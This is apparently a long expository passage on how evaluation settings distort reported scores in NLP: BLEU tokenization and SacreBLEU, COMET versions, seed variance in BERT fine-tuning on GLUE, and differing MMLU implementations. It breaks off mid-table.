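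Suppose the reference is "The editor saves rich-text files by default." and a system writes "The editor stores rich-text files by default." Some tokenizers keep "rich-text" as one token, and others split it into "rich", "-" and "text".

| | "rich-text" as one token | "rich-text" as three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens that match | 7 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| Runs of two | 5 of 7 | 7 of 9 |
| Runs of three | 3 of 6 | 5 of 8 |
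| Runs of four | 2 of 5 | 4 of 7 |
| BLEU | 59.5 | 70.7 |

The system got one word wrong in both columns. Splitting adds 11 points because one of the correct words then counts as three tokens and is part of more matching runs.

Splitting can also lower the score. If the system had written "saves" correctly but "formatted" instead of "rich-text", it would score 50.0 with "rich-text" kept whole and 38.9 with it split. The same runs of tokens match in both cases, but the split reference has ten tokens and the output has only eight, so the brevity penalty applies.

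The effect is much smaller on a whole test set, because most sentences contain no such word and BLEU sums the matches over all sentences before computing the precisions.

### One system, several BLEU scores

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured how much smaller. Post took the output, in twelve translation directions, of online-B, a system from the 2017 evaluation at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Post then tokenized the output and reference in three common ways: with the Moses tokenizer, with the Moses tokenizer plus splitting of compounds like "rich-text", and with the tokenization built into WMT's scoring script. Six of the twelve directions are shown here.

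| Direction | Moses | Moses, compounds split | WMT script | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 25.8 | 26.1 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| English to Finnish | 22.2 | 22.6 | 22.0 | 0.6 |
| English to Russian | 33.3 | 33.3 | 32.0 | 1.3 |
| English to Turkish | 18.5 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| German to English | 31.2 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 1.8 |
| Russian to English | 36.4 | 36.7 | 36.9 | 0.5 |

The largest range was 1.8 points and the average over all twelve directions was about 1.0, which is more than many papers claim as an improvement. The WMT script gave a higher score than the plain Moses tokenizer in nine directions and a lower one in three, so a reader can't convert one kind of score into the other by adding a constant.

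Other settings widen the spread. Some groups lowercase everything before scoring, and many papers don't report whether they did. Online-B's German-to-English BLEU score is 31.2 with the Moses tokenizer and capitals kept, and 34.2 with the WMT script and lowercased text. Some test sets also have more than one reference translation, which gives the output more chances to match. Online-B's English-to-Finnish score was 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two.

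Post also simulated a plausible mistake. Older systems replaced rare words with a placeholder, and a group might run the same replacement on the reference translation, so that the placeholders count as matches. This raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. The scenario is hypothetical, but an early version of Post's own software accidentally preprocessed the reference, which shifted scores by half a point.

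These shifts are all systematic, but sampling error on such test sets is about as large. In the documentation of SacreBLEU, the tool Post built in response, the 95 percent intervals for English-to-German systems from 2017 are about ±0.6 points. Card and colleagues estimated that 2,000 sentences give about 75 percent power to detect a 1-point BLEU difference. Translation test sets are therefore just about big enough to detect the gains that researchers report, but changing the tokenizer can produce a gain of the same size on a test set of any length.

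### What the papers left out

If every paper described its scoring, readers could at least recompute comparable numbers. Post tried to find out how seven influential papers had prepared the reference translations.

| Paper | Who tokenized the reference |
|---|---|
| Chiang (2005) | the scoring script, in lowercase |
| Bahdanau and colleagues (2014) | unclear |
| Luong and colleagues (2015) | unclear whether the researchers or the script |
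| Jean and colleagues (2015) | the researchers |
| Wu and colleagues (2016) | the researchers, unclear whether in lowercase |
| Vaswani and colleagues (2017) | the researchers, unclear whether in lowercase |
| Gehring and colleagues (2017) | scores for both |

Four of the seven papers are unclear, including the 2017 paper by Vaswani and colleagues that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In another paper, Luong and colleagues split compounds but mentioned this only on the project's web page.

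Even the name of a test set could be ambiguous. Many papers report results on the English-German set from WMT 2014, which exists in two versions. The organizers found problems in the data during the evaluation and removed about a tenth of it, leaving 2,737 sentences. They later corrected the removed sentences and released the full set of 3,004. Many researchers didn't know there were two versions and didn't say which one they had used.

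### An older precedent from parsing

Post modeled a solution on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Researchers have scored parsers with the PARSEVAL metric since 1991. A parser marks phrases, such as a noun phrase from the third word to the fifth, and PARSEVAL counts how many also appear in the correct tree with the same label and endpoints.

PARSEVAL has hidden settings too, such as whether punctuation counts. *jp-evalb* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence "No, it wasn't Black Monday." A tagger that gets one word wrong is 87.5 percent accurate if the comma and full stop count and 83.3 percent accurate if they don't. Parsing researchers settled such questions by all using the same program, evalb, with the same parameter file. According to Post, this made scores safely comparable across papers for decades.

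Evalb requires the parser's words and sentence boundaries to match the reference exactly and reports an error if they don't, whereas a BLEU script will compute a score from any two texts. This strictness is an advantage over BLEU, but it also limits where evalb is useful. *SParseval* replaced it for speech, where recognition errors make mismatched words unavoidable, and Park and colleagues wrote their program for parsers that do their own tokenization.

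### What SacreBLEU does

WMT's script already tokenized the reference itself, but it required users to wrap their data in XML, a markup format. Many researchers preferred a simpler Moses script that left tokenization to them. SacreBLEU is as easy to use as the simpler script and gives the same scores as WMT's. The user names a test set, and the program downloads it and hands over only the sentences to be translated. The user returns ordinary untokenized text. SacreBLEU then tokenizes output and reference in the same way, computes the score and prints a string with the settings. The string starts with the name of the metric, followed by the settings, joined by plus signs. Post's example has seven of them:

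| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c.mixed | capitals kept, so "Editor" and "editor" do not match |
| l.en-de | from English to German |
| #.1 | one reference translation |
| s.exp | exponential smoothing, which substitutes a small value if no run of some length matches, because a single zero would make the whole score zero |
| t.wmt14 | the WMT 2014 test set of 2,737 sentences (the full set is "wmt14/full") |
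| tok.13a | the tokenization of WMT's script, mteval-v13a |
| v.1.2.10 | the version of SacreBLEU |

Newer versions of SacreBLEU print a string such as `nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`, which no longer includes the language pair or the test set. Two papers that used different versions of the 2014 test set could therefore report identical strings, so authors have to name the test set separately.

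SacreBLEU's default tokenizer, 13a, handles some languages badly, including Japanese, which is written without spaces. In an example from SacreBLEU's documentation, the same Japanese output scores 2.1 with 13a and 14.5 with a Japanese tokenizer. SacreBLEU can't detect the language by itself, but it selects the right tokenizer if the user specifies the language pair.

Later versions of SacreBLEU also test whether the difference between two systems is significant. They use a paired bootstrap because McNemar's test needs each item to be marked right or wrong, which BLEU doesn't do. The program draws sentences at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until it has a set of the original size, then scores both systems on it. It does this 1,000 times to see how much the gap between their scores varies by chance.

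In the documentation's example of English-to-German translation, the LIUM system scores 26.6 and online-B scores 26.7. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Post reported 25.8 for online-B with the Moses tokenizer. A paper that compared that score with LIUM's 26.6 would have shown LIUM ahead by 0.8 points.

### How researchers used it

Copying BLEU scores from other papers became common just as SacreBLEU arrived. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 for *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*. BLEU appeared in 98.8 percent of them. Before 2015, papers rarely compared their systems with copied scores, but in 2019 and 2020 nearly 40 percent did, and not always with SacreBLEU. Papers that did use SacreBLEU often left out the version string that records its settings.

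Significance testing declined as more papers copied scores from other papers. Its use peaked at 65 percent of papers in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. The two trends are connected because a paired test needs the other system's translations, which a copied score doesn't include.

Marie and colleagues showed what copying can do with two systems from WMT 2020. From Japanese to English, NiuTrans scored 26.6 and Tohoku 25.5. Normalizing the punctuation and applying an aggressive Moses tokenizer raised Tohoku's score to 27.8, enough to reverse the order. (Human judges had in fact ranked Tohoku first, but the tokenizer deserves no credit for that.)

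They also replaced one sentence of Tohoku's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the paired bootstrap found no significant difference. Because BLEU pools its counts across sentences, one very long sentence can dominate the score. But more than a third of the bootstrap samples will not contain that sentence, and in those the two outputs are identical. The size of a BLEU gap is therefore a poor guide to whether it is statistically significant.

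SacreBLEU standardizes only the scoring. When Marie and colleagues lowered the maximum sentence length in the training data from 120 tokens to 60, the same English-to-German model's BLEU score dropped from 30.9 to 26.6. Papers rarely describe this filtering step. In 2019 and 2020, 38.5 percent of papers claimed that a method was better after comparing systems whose data or data preparation differed.

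Uptake of SacreBLEU later improved. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024) surveyed 345 papers from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023. Of the 341 that used BLEU, 183 referred to SacreBLEU and 36 to Moses, while 122 did not make clear how they had computed the score. At least 40 used the bootstrap to test significance.

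Cavalin and colleagues mainly argue that researchers should average BLEU over sentences instead of pooling the counts. They report that pooled BLEU on a full test set is no more reliable than BLEU on a single sentence, which is hard to believe. The average score over bootstrap samples should be close to the ordinary score. The two are close in SacreBLEU's documentation (22.67 and 22.68), but in Cavalin and colleagues' data they averaged 43 and 29 over all systems. An error in how they called the software seems more likely than a flaw in BLEU that everyone else had missed.

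### COMET and its versions

BLEU penalizes a good translation that uses different words from the reference, so researchers have been moving to learned metrics. The most popular is COMET, a family of neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. A typical COMET model takes the source sentence, the translation and the reference, and predicts the rating a human would give. Its scores agree with human judgements much better than BLEU scores do, and researchers don't have to agree on a tokenization to use it.

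Comparing COMET scores requires an agreed software version. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, scored one system's translations with the same COMET model under two releases of the COMET software. Moving from the old release to the new one raised the English-to-German score from 0.796 to 0.837 and lowered the English-to-Chinese score from 0.911 to 0.862. Researchers with an outdated installation of Python get the old release automatically, even when they ask for the latest.

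Running the model with less precise numbers can do more damage. Half precision changed almost nothing, but 8-bit precision raised the English-to-German score from 0.822 to 0.852. It also reduced how often the metric agreed with human judges about which of two systems was better, from 88.5 percent of pairs at full precision to 38.5 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Zouhar and colleagues found that at least 12 percent of 417 papers with COMET scores didn't specify which COMET model they had used. They copied Post's remedy with sacreCOMET, a small program that prints a string with the versions of Python and COMET, the numerical precision and the model.

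The version string that SacreBLEU reports can't show whether a system was optimized for the metric. Developers can have a system produce many candidate translations and keep the one that scores highest on COMET. At WMT 2024, a system that selected its output this way led on every automatic metric but did less well with human judges.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use metrics to select their output, and say that a ranking by human judges will replace it. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, found no human evaluation in 55 of the roughly 80 translation papers from three large 2025 conferences where they thought it was called for. Marie and colleagues had earlier found it missing from more than 85 percent of papers, but they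 counted every paper, whether or not it called for human evaluation, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) notes that virtually all papers used BLEU as their main metric until recently, and that WMT has begun to recommend newer metrics alongside it. Careful authors now report BLEU much as Post wanted. For example, *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) gives the full SacreBLEU signature strings and tests score differences with 10,000 bootstrap samples.

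The older practice also continues. *Machine Translation between English and Syriac (East Syriac Dialect)* (2026) adds a panel of native speakers, which most papers lack, but computes BLEU with "the Moses scoring scripts" and justifies the metric as allowing direct comparison with related work. Moses includes one script that tokenizes the reference and another that leaves this to the user, so readers cannot tell from that description which earlier scores are comparable.

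## The GLUE task suite and BERT fine-tuning with different random seeds

SacreBLEU standardized how research groups scored translations, but each group still trained its own system. GLUE, the suite of English comprehension tasks that most language-model papers reported results on around 2019, also scored models in a shared way and left training to each group. On its smallest tasks, retraining the same model with a different random seed could change the score by more than switching to a new model would.

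### What GLUE fixed and what it left open

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, put together nine tasks, all built from existing datasets.

| Task | What the model decides | Training items | Test items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | 67,000 | 1,800 | accuracy |
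| MRPC | whether two news sentences are paraphrases | 3,700 | 1,700 | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 7,000 | 1,400 | correlation with human ratings |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | 364,000 | 391,000 | accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 393,000 | 20,000 | accuracy |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 105,000 | 5,400 | accuracy |
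| RTE | whether one sentence implies another | 2,500 | 3,000 | accuracy |
| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | 634 | 146 | accuracy |

F1 and the Matthews correlation are alternatives to accuracy for tasks where one answer is much more common than the other. A model that guesses gets a Matthews correlation of 0, and a perfect model gets 1. Papers usually multiply this score by 100.

All teams train and validate on the same items. The test items come without labels, so teams upload their systems' answers to a server, which returns a score for each task and an unweighted average across tasks. The average determines the leaderboard position. Each user can submit only twice a day, to stop people from tuning on the test set.

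GLUE therefore fixed the data, the metrics and access to the test labels, but left each team to choose the model's design, the text preparation, the hyperparameters and the number of attempts. SentEval had put the same simple classifier on top of every encoder, which ruled out models that read two sentences together. Wang and colleagues wanted to allow such models, and most of the progress on GLUE came from them. As a result, two submissions on the leaderboard could differ in everything that happened before the upload.

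GLUE's nine-task average gives WNLI's 146 items the same weight as QQP's 391,000. At 65 percent accuracy, the standard error on WNLI is 3.9 points, which adds 0.4 points of uncertainty to the average, while QQP adds less than 0.01. WNLI's validation set also repeats sentences from the training set with the opposite label, so a model that memorizes the training data gets those sentences wrong. None of the baselines that Wang and colleagues tested beat the 65.1 percent that comes from always giving the most common answer. *BERT* (2018) left WNLI out of its average, so its figure isn't the official GLUE score.

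In 2019 many of the same researchers released SuperGLUE, a harder suite that also used hidden test labels, an evaluation server and a single average score. It kept RTE and added other small tasks.

### Fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times

BERT is a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. To fine-tune it for a GLUE task, researchers replace its output layer with a new one and continue training the whole network on the task's examples, usually for three epochs (passes through the data). The random seed sets the starting values of the new layer and the order in which the network sees the examples. The new layer has only about 2,000 of the 340 million parameters in BERT's large version.

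In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT many times with the same pretrained weights and hyperparameters, varying only the random seeds, with one for initialization and another for data order. On each of three small tasks, they ran every combination of 25 initializations and 25 data orders, for a total of 625 runs per task. On the larger SST-2, they ran every combination of 15 initializations and 15 data orders, for a total of 225 runs.

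| Task | Validation items | Earlier published BERT scores | Best run | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 409 | 90.7 and 88.0 | 91.4 | 6.1 |
| RTE | 277 | 70.0 and 70.4 | 77.3 | 6.9 |
| CoLA | 1,043 | 62.1 and 60.6 | 67.6 | 10.1 |
| SST-2 | 873 | 92.5 and 93.2 | 95.1 | 0.28 |

*Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (2018) reports a score of 70.0 for BERT on RTE, which corresponds to 194 right answers out of 277. The paper on RoBERTa, a later model with the same design as BERT and more pretraining, reports 70.4 for BERT, or 195 right answers. The best run got 214. On MRPC, BERT's best run scored higher than the published results of RoBERTa (90.9) and two other successors. Someone who saw only those numbers would have concluded that the newer pretraining methods didn't help models recognize paraphrases.

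The scores behind the standard deviation of 7 points fell into two groups rather than spreading evenly around an average. On the three small tasks, some runs failed to train and scored about as well as always giving the most common answer would, which is 53 percent on RTE. The rest clustered much higher. The standard deviation on RTE was still 6.6 with the initialization fixed and 6.7 with the data order fixed, so neither seed alone was responsible for the variation.

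Dodge and colleagues also argue that some seeds are better than others, because the best and worst seeds on each task differed significantly. This test is too lenient. The best and worst of 25 equally good seeds will usually differ with a p-value of about 0.01 because they are the extremes, and five of the eight reported p-values are between 0.003 and 0.033. The other three are much smaller, and one initialization ranked among the top three on all four tasks, so some seeds may in fact be better.

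Random seeds alone don't explain the gap between the published scores and the best score on SST-2. If scores there vary by only 0.28 points, the best of 225 runs should be about 0.8 points above the average run, but the published scores are 1.9 and 2.6 points below the best. Something else must have differed between the papers. One possible cause is that Dodge and colleagues checked each model on the validation set many times during training, which they found raises the best score.

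### Reporting the best of several runs

*BERT* reports that fine-tuning the large model was "sometimes unstable on small datasets", so Google's researchers ran several random restarts and kept the model that did best on the validation set. The paper doesn't give the number of restarts. Other groups adopted the practice. *TRANS-BLSTM* (2020) cites BERT for this procedure and reports its scores on the same validation set it used to select models. One of its smaller models scores 84.77 on that set, compared with 84.63 for the BERT baseline. GLUE's own baselines are also the best of three runs.

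The expected best score from k runs rises as k grows, whatever the model. If a share F of all runs score at or below some value, the chance that k runs all do so is F to the power k. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score is 1.16 standard deviations above the average for 5 runs, 1.54 for 10 and about 3.1 for 625.

Suppose a model averages 70 percent on a 277-item validation set, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Some of that spread comes from real differences in model quality, and the rest comes from luck with these particular items, which would come out differently on new ones. If the real differences have a standard deviation of 2.0 points and the luck 1.5 (the squares add up to 2.5²), then 64 percent of the top-scoring run's expected lead over the average is real.

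| Runs | Expected best validation score | Expected accuracy of that run on new items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 71.9 |
| 10 | 73.8 | 72.5 |
| 25 | 74.9 | 73.1 |
| 625 | 77.8 | 75.0 |

A group that reports the best of ten runs will typically score almost 4 points higher than a group that reports a single run of the same model. More than 1 point of that gap disappears on new items. The rest is real, but it applies only to the one copy of the model that happened to train well. That helps anyone who downloads that copy, but researchers can't use it to judge whether the model or training method is better than another unless both had the same number of runs.

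The 77.3 on RTE is inflated in the same way, because Dodge and colleagues chose the best of 625 runs by validation score and then reported that same score. Using the invented figures in the table, luck would account for nearly 3 points of such a lead with 277 items. This is only a rough guide, since real scores don't follow a bell curve when many runs fail. The researchers present 77.3 to show how misleading a single reported number can be, not as BERT's true ability.

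"Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models: Weight Initializations, Data Orders, and Early Stopping" recommends reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of runs, so that readers can compare two models given the same number of runs. On all four tasks, the expected best score was still rising at the largest number of runs. The paper also suggests starting many runs and dropping the worst early to reduce computation. With enough computing time for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan it found was to start 41, stop 30 of them after 30 percent of training and finish the other 11. This saves money for a company that wants one good model, but it makes comparisons between papers less reliable unless the papers report it, because it allows more attempts in the same computing time.

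A team that selects a model on the validation set and submits it once to GLUE's hidden test set gets an unbiased score for that model, although the leaderboard doesn't show how many runs the team discarded. Researchers who study seeds need to score hundreds of runs, but the server allows only two submissions a day, so for RTE they use the 277 validation items instead of the 3,000 test items. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) split the validation set in half, to select on one part and report on the other, which left about 138 items for each.

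Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, had used the same split to study model selection. They trained 50 models per task and repeatedly drew random subsets of them, each time picking the model with the best validation score and looking up its score on the other half. When the subsets grew too large, the expected test score began to fall, which they attribute to overfitting the validation set. But luck alone should only make the gains level off. Large subsets nearly always lead to the same few of the 50 models being picked, so the fall may only mean that those models did poorly on the other half. Their advice to stop at 5 or 10 runs is still sensible, because most of the benefit comes from the first few runs.

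### Why so many runs failed

Most researchers blamed the failed runs on the small training sets, or on "catastrophic forgetting", where a network loses what it learned in pretraining. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, tested the first explanation by cutting three GLUE training sets down to 1,000 examples. Many more runs failed when they trained for the usual three epochs. The failures almost disappeared when they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, so small datasets had been getting too few training steps.

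Forgetting occurred in the failed runs, but as a symptom of the failure. The training loss stayed at the level of guessing, so the network hadn't learned a new task that could displace the old one. The gradients, which determine how each layer changes, had shrunk to almost nothing in the lower layers, so training still updated only the top of the network.

Part of the cause was two missing lines of code. The Adam optimizer keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves each weight in proportion to m/√v. With the usual settings, both averages start at zero and change slowly:

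m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g  
v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

After Adam's first step, its running average of the gradient, m, is a tenth of the gradient g, and its running average of the squared gradient, v, is a thousandth of g². Both are too small, but v is much further off, so the ratio m/√v is about 3.2 times too large. Adam corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ at step t. BERT's original code left out this correction, so its steps were up to 6.6 times too large around step 12, 3.2 times at step 100 and still 1.3 times at step 1,000.

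The missing correction hardly matters on a large task. Three epochs of MNLI in batches of 32 take about 37,000 steps, nearly all of them after the error has faded. RTE takes about 230 steps, and the last one is still more than twice the intended size. The standard recipe also raises the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training to keep early steps small, and the missing correction works against that.

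Zhang and colleagues traced the omission from BERT's code into six other libraries, including Hugging Face's Transformers, which switched to the corrected version in July 2019, and jiant, a toolkit that GLUE's creators had recommended for their own benchmark. As with the padding error in SentEval, shared code made everyone's results consistent but not correct. Without the correction, 48 percent of the runs on RTE scored below 55 percent, barely better than guessing. Keeping the best of several runs helped to hide these failures, because at that rate all five runs in a group of five seeds would fail only 2.5 percent of the time.

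Mosbach and colleagues recommend using the corrected optimizer and training for 20 epochs instead of 3. The table shows their results over 25 seeds. Mixout, an earlier remedy, randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during training.

| | RTE: mean | RTE: standard deviation | RTE: best | CoLA: mean | CoLA: standard deviation | CoLA: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 |
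| Mixout | 65.3 | 7.9 | 74.4 | 51.9 | 20.9 | 64.0 |
| 20 epochs, corrected | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |

On RTE, the original recipe has a fairly small standard deviation only because most of its runs failed. The new recipe's improvement shows in the mean, which is 16 points higher. Comparing only the best runs can also change which method looks better. Mixout's best RTE run beats the new recipe's by 3 points, although its average run is 2 points worse.

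Zhang and colleagues also used the fixed optimizer to retest several published techniques for stabilizing BERT, including Mixout. The benefits shrank, probably because the techniques had been compensating for the optimizer error, and some did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The method from the STILTs paper, which fine-tunes on a larger related task first, remained effective. It raised the average RTE score from 69.5 to 81.8, but it needs a lot of extra labelled data.

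The fixes eliminated the failed runs but not the ordinary variance between runs. A standard deviation of 2.7 points on RTE corresponds to seven or eight items. In Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, runs with nearly identical training loss still differ by that much, and no one has traced this variance to missing lines of code.

All of these experiments start from one pretrained BERT. Pretraining also involves random choices, and *The MultiBERTs* (2021) repeated it with different seeds. The original BERT scored within the range of the new models on most tasks, but it beat all of them on QQP and did worse than they did on SQuAD, a question-answering test. The researchers attribute these gaps partly to chance and partly to differences in the training setup.

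### Could the test sets detect the claimed gains?

Even with the seeds settled, a GLUE score still has the sampling error of its test set. Card and colleagues calculated the minimum detectable effect for each GLUE task that uses accuracy. For this they needed to know how often two models disagree, which nobody can compute from leaderboard scores, so they obtained the test-set answers of ten strong models and fitted a formula:

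agreement ≈ 0.41 + 0.58 × (accuracy of the weaker model) − 0.47 × (accuracy gap)

This predicts that a model slightly better than the May 2020 RTE leader, which scored 91.7 percent, will disagree with that leader on about 5.8 percent of items. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.058/3,000), or 0.44 points, and 2.8 times that is 1.23 points.

They compared these thresholds with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result, and used past results to predict the size of the next gain. All figures except the number of items are in percentage points.

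| Task | Test items | Minimum detectable effect | Mean claimed gain | Predicted next gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 | −1.17 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 1.11 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| MNLI, same genres as training | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| MNLI, other genres | 9,847 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 0.34 |
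| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

WNLI, MRPC and SST-2 were too small for the gains that researchers were claiming on them, and Card and colleagues suggest enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or retiring them. RTE's 3,000 items were enough, mainly because models were still improving quickly on it. The last column is less encouraging. As scores approached their ceiling, the expected gains shrank faster than the detectable ones, and only QNLI was still large enough for the next improvement. (The negative value for WNLI is an artefact of fitting a straight line.)

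The analysis covers 57 claims of improvement in 14 papers, most of which didn't report a significance test. Only 46 percent of the claims were predicted to have adequate power, and about half would have been significant. These are estimates from fitted formulas, because Card and colleagues didn't have every model's answers. They are good enough to show that the problem was common, but not to identify which claims were wrong.

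Researchers who report validation scores can reliably detect only much larger differences. For a model with about 70 percent accuracy on RTE's 277 validation items, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of nearly 8 points, about the difference between the published score of 70.0 and the best seed's 77.3. This estimate is an extrapolation, because most of the ten models used to derive the formula were far more accurate.

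The calculation is harder for translation because BLEU isn't an average over sentences. To see how large a BLEU gap arises by chance, a randomization test swaps the two systems' translations of randomly chosen sentences and recomputes the gap, repeating this thousands of times. Card and colleagues measured how much each swap changes the gap in four comparisons of English-to-German systems. About one swap in eight changed nothing, and the effects of the others followed a sharply peaked distribution with long tails. They simulated test sets from this pattern and estimated that 2,000 sentences give 75 percent power to detect a 1-point difference. Their fitted values imply a standard error of roughly 0.4 points for the difference. The four comparisons gave similar values, but all came from one language pair.

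All these thresholds apply to comparisons between two particular trained models. Card and colleagues left out training variance because papers reported too little about it, but for claims about methods, training variance matters more than the number of test items. Suppose again that real accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each method is trained once, training alone gives the difference between them a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The minimum detectable effect on RTE then rises from 1.2 points to about 8, and a test set of a million items would barely lower it.

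### Seeds in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have been slow to act on this. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) report in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* that an earlier survey of 85 language-processing papers found risky uses of seeds in more than half, and that 24 used a single fixed seed.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with five seeds on 13 GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks. The standard deviation was below 0.2 points on QQP and QNLI. On SuperGLUE's version of RTE, it was 18.2 points and the average score was 69.6, compared with an average of 84.0 on GLUE's version. About two of the five runs collapsing to guessing would produce numbers like these, so some runs evidently still failed. The standard deviation correlated only weakly with training-set size (−0.25). Runs with similar scores also disagreed on many individual items. On WiC, a test of word meanings,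 scores varied by 2.8 points, but two runs typically gave different answers to 21 percent of the items.

Averaging over tasks helps, but not enough for close comparisons. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) fine-tuned three versions of a small model on seven GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks with two seeds. Changing the seed raised the versions' average scores by 0.37 to 0.58 points, while the versions differed by at most 0.16 points with one seed and 0.31 with the other. The proposed method came first with both seeds, and the other two versions swapped places. If all three were equally good, there would still be a one in three chance of the same version coming first both times, so this is weak evidence that the proposed method is better.

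Fine-tuning can also be unpredictable for a model about 100 times the size of BERT. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. As in the BERT experiments, the seed set only the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. Runs with three different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-item benchmark, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4.

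They calculate a sampling error of ±3.4 points for a benchmark of that size and estimate that the variation from training is roughly twice that. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and the 95 percent interval for theirs extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Their conclusion that single-run comparisons are unreliable doesn't depend on the exact value. They had spent weeks interpreting smaller differences between training recipes before running this check, which invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

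The bad run failed differently from BERT's. It still reasoned in Greek on nearly every item, but it left out the requested answer line 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the other two runs. It scored 35.6 on logic questions, while the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. Part of the apparent loss of reasoning ability may therefore have been an answer-extraction problem that depended on the seed.

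Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that confirming their largest single-run difference, 6.3 points, with 90 percent power would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and that confirming a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40. They lacked the resources for either. The one accuracy effect they still defend, a 6.9-point drop from adding a second training phase, is based on a comparison across 15 separately trained models.

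## Three implementations of the MMLU exam

Once language models could answer questions straight from a prompt, evaluators could download a finished model, give it an exam and count the right answers, without fine-tuning it or choosing a training seed. MMLU is one of the most widely reported exams of this kind. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) describes a test set of 14,079 four-option questions in 57 subjects. At 64 percent accuracy, the standard error is 0.4 points, yet in 2023 the same model had two MMLU scores almost 15 points apart.

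### The dispute over the Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard began when a team at Hugging Face tried to compare published models and couldn't reproduce the reported scores. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, developers gave no reproducible code and often used settings that favoured their own model. The team decided to run every model itself, with the same questions in the same order. It used the Language Model Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. An evaluation harness is shared software that runs many benchmarks through one pipeline.

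Users soon noticed that LLaMA-65B, the Meta model then at the top of the leaderboard, scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the software. Meta's researchers had adapted the code released by MMLU's creators, while the leaderboard used EleutherAI's evaluation harness. Stanford University's HELM, another harness, had a third implementation. All three put five solved examples before each question but worded the prompt slightly differently.

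| | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line that names the subject | yes | yes, with an extra space | no |
| Before the question | nothing | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Before the options | nothing | nothing | "Choices:" |

They also read the model's answer differently. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

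- The original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's answer.
- HELM takes the most probable token of all and marks the question right only if that token is the correct letter.
- The EleutherAI harness, in the version behind the first leaderboard, computed the probability of each full answer, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

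Multiplying token probabilities penalizes long answers, because each extra token lowers the product. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens. The invented figures below are for a question whose correct answer is B. The model's most probable next token is the word "Zygote", at 30 percent.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the full answer | Probability of the full answer | Log-probability per token |
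|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 6 | 0.04% | −1.30 |
| B | 25% | 10 | 0.20% | −0.62 |
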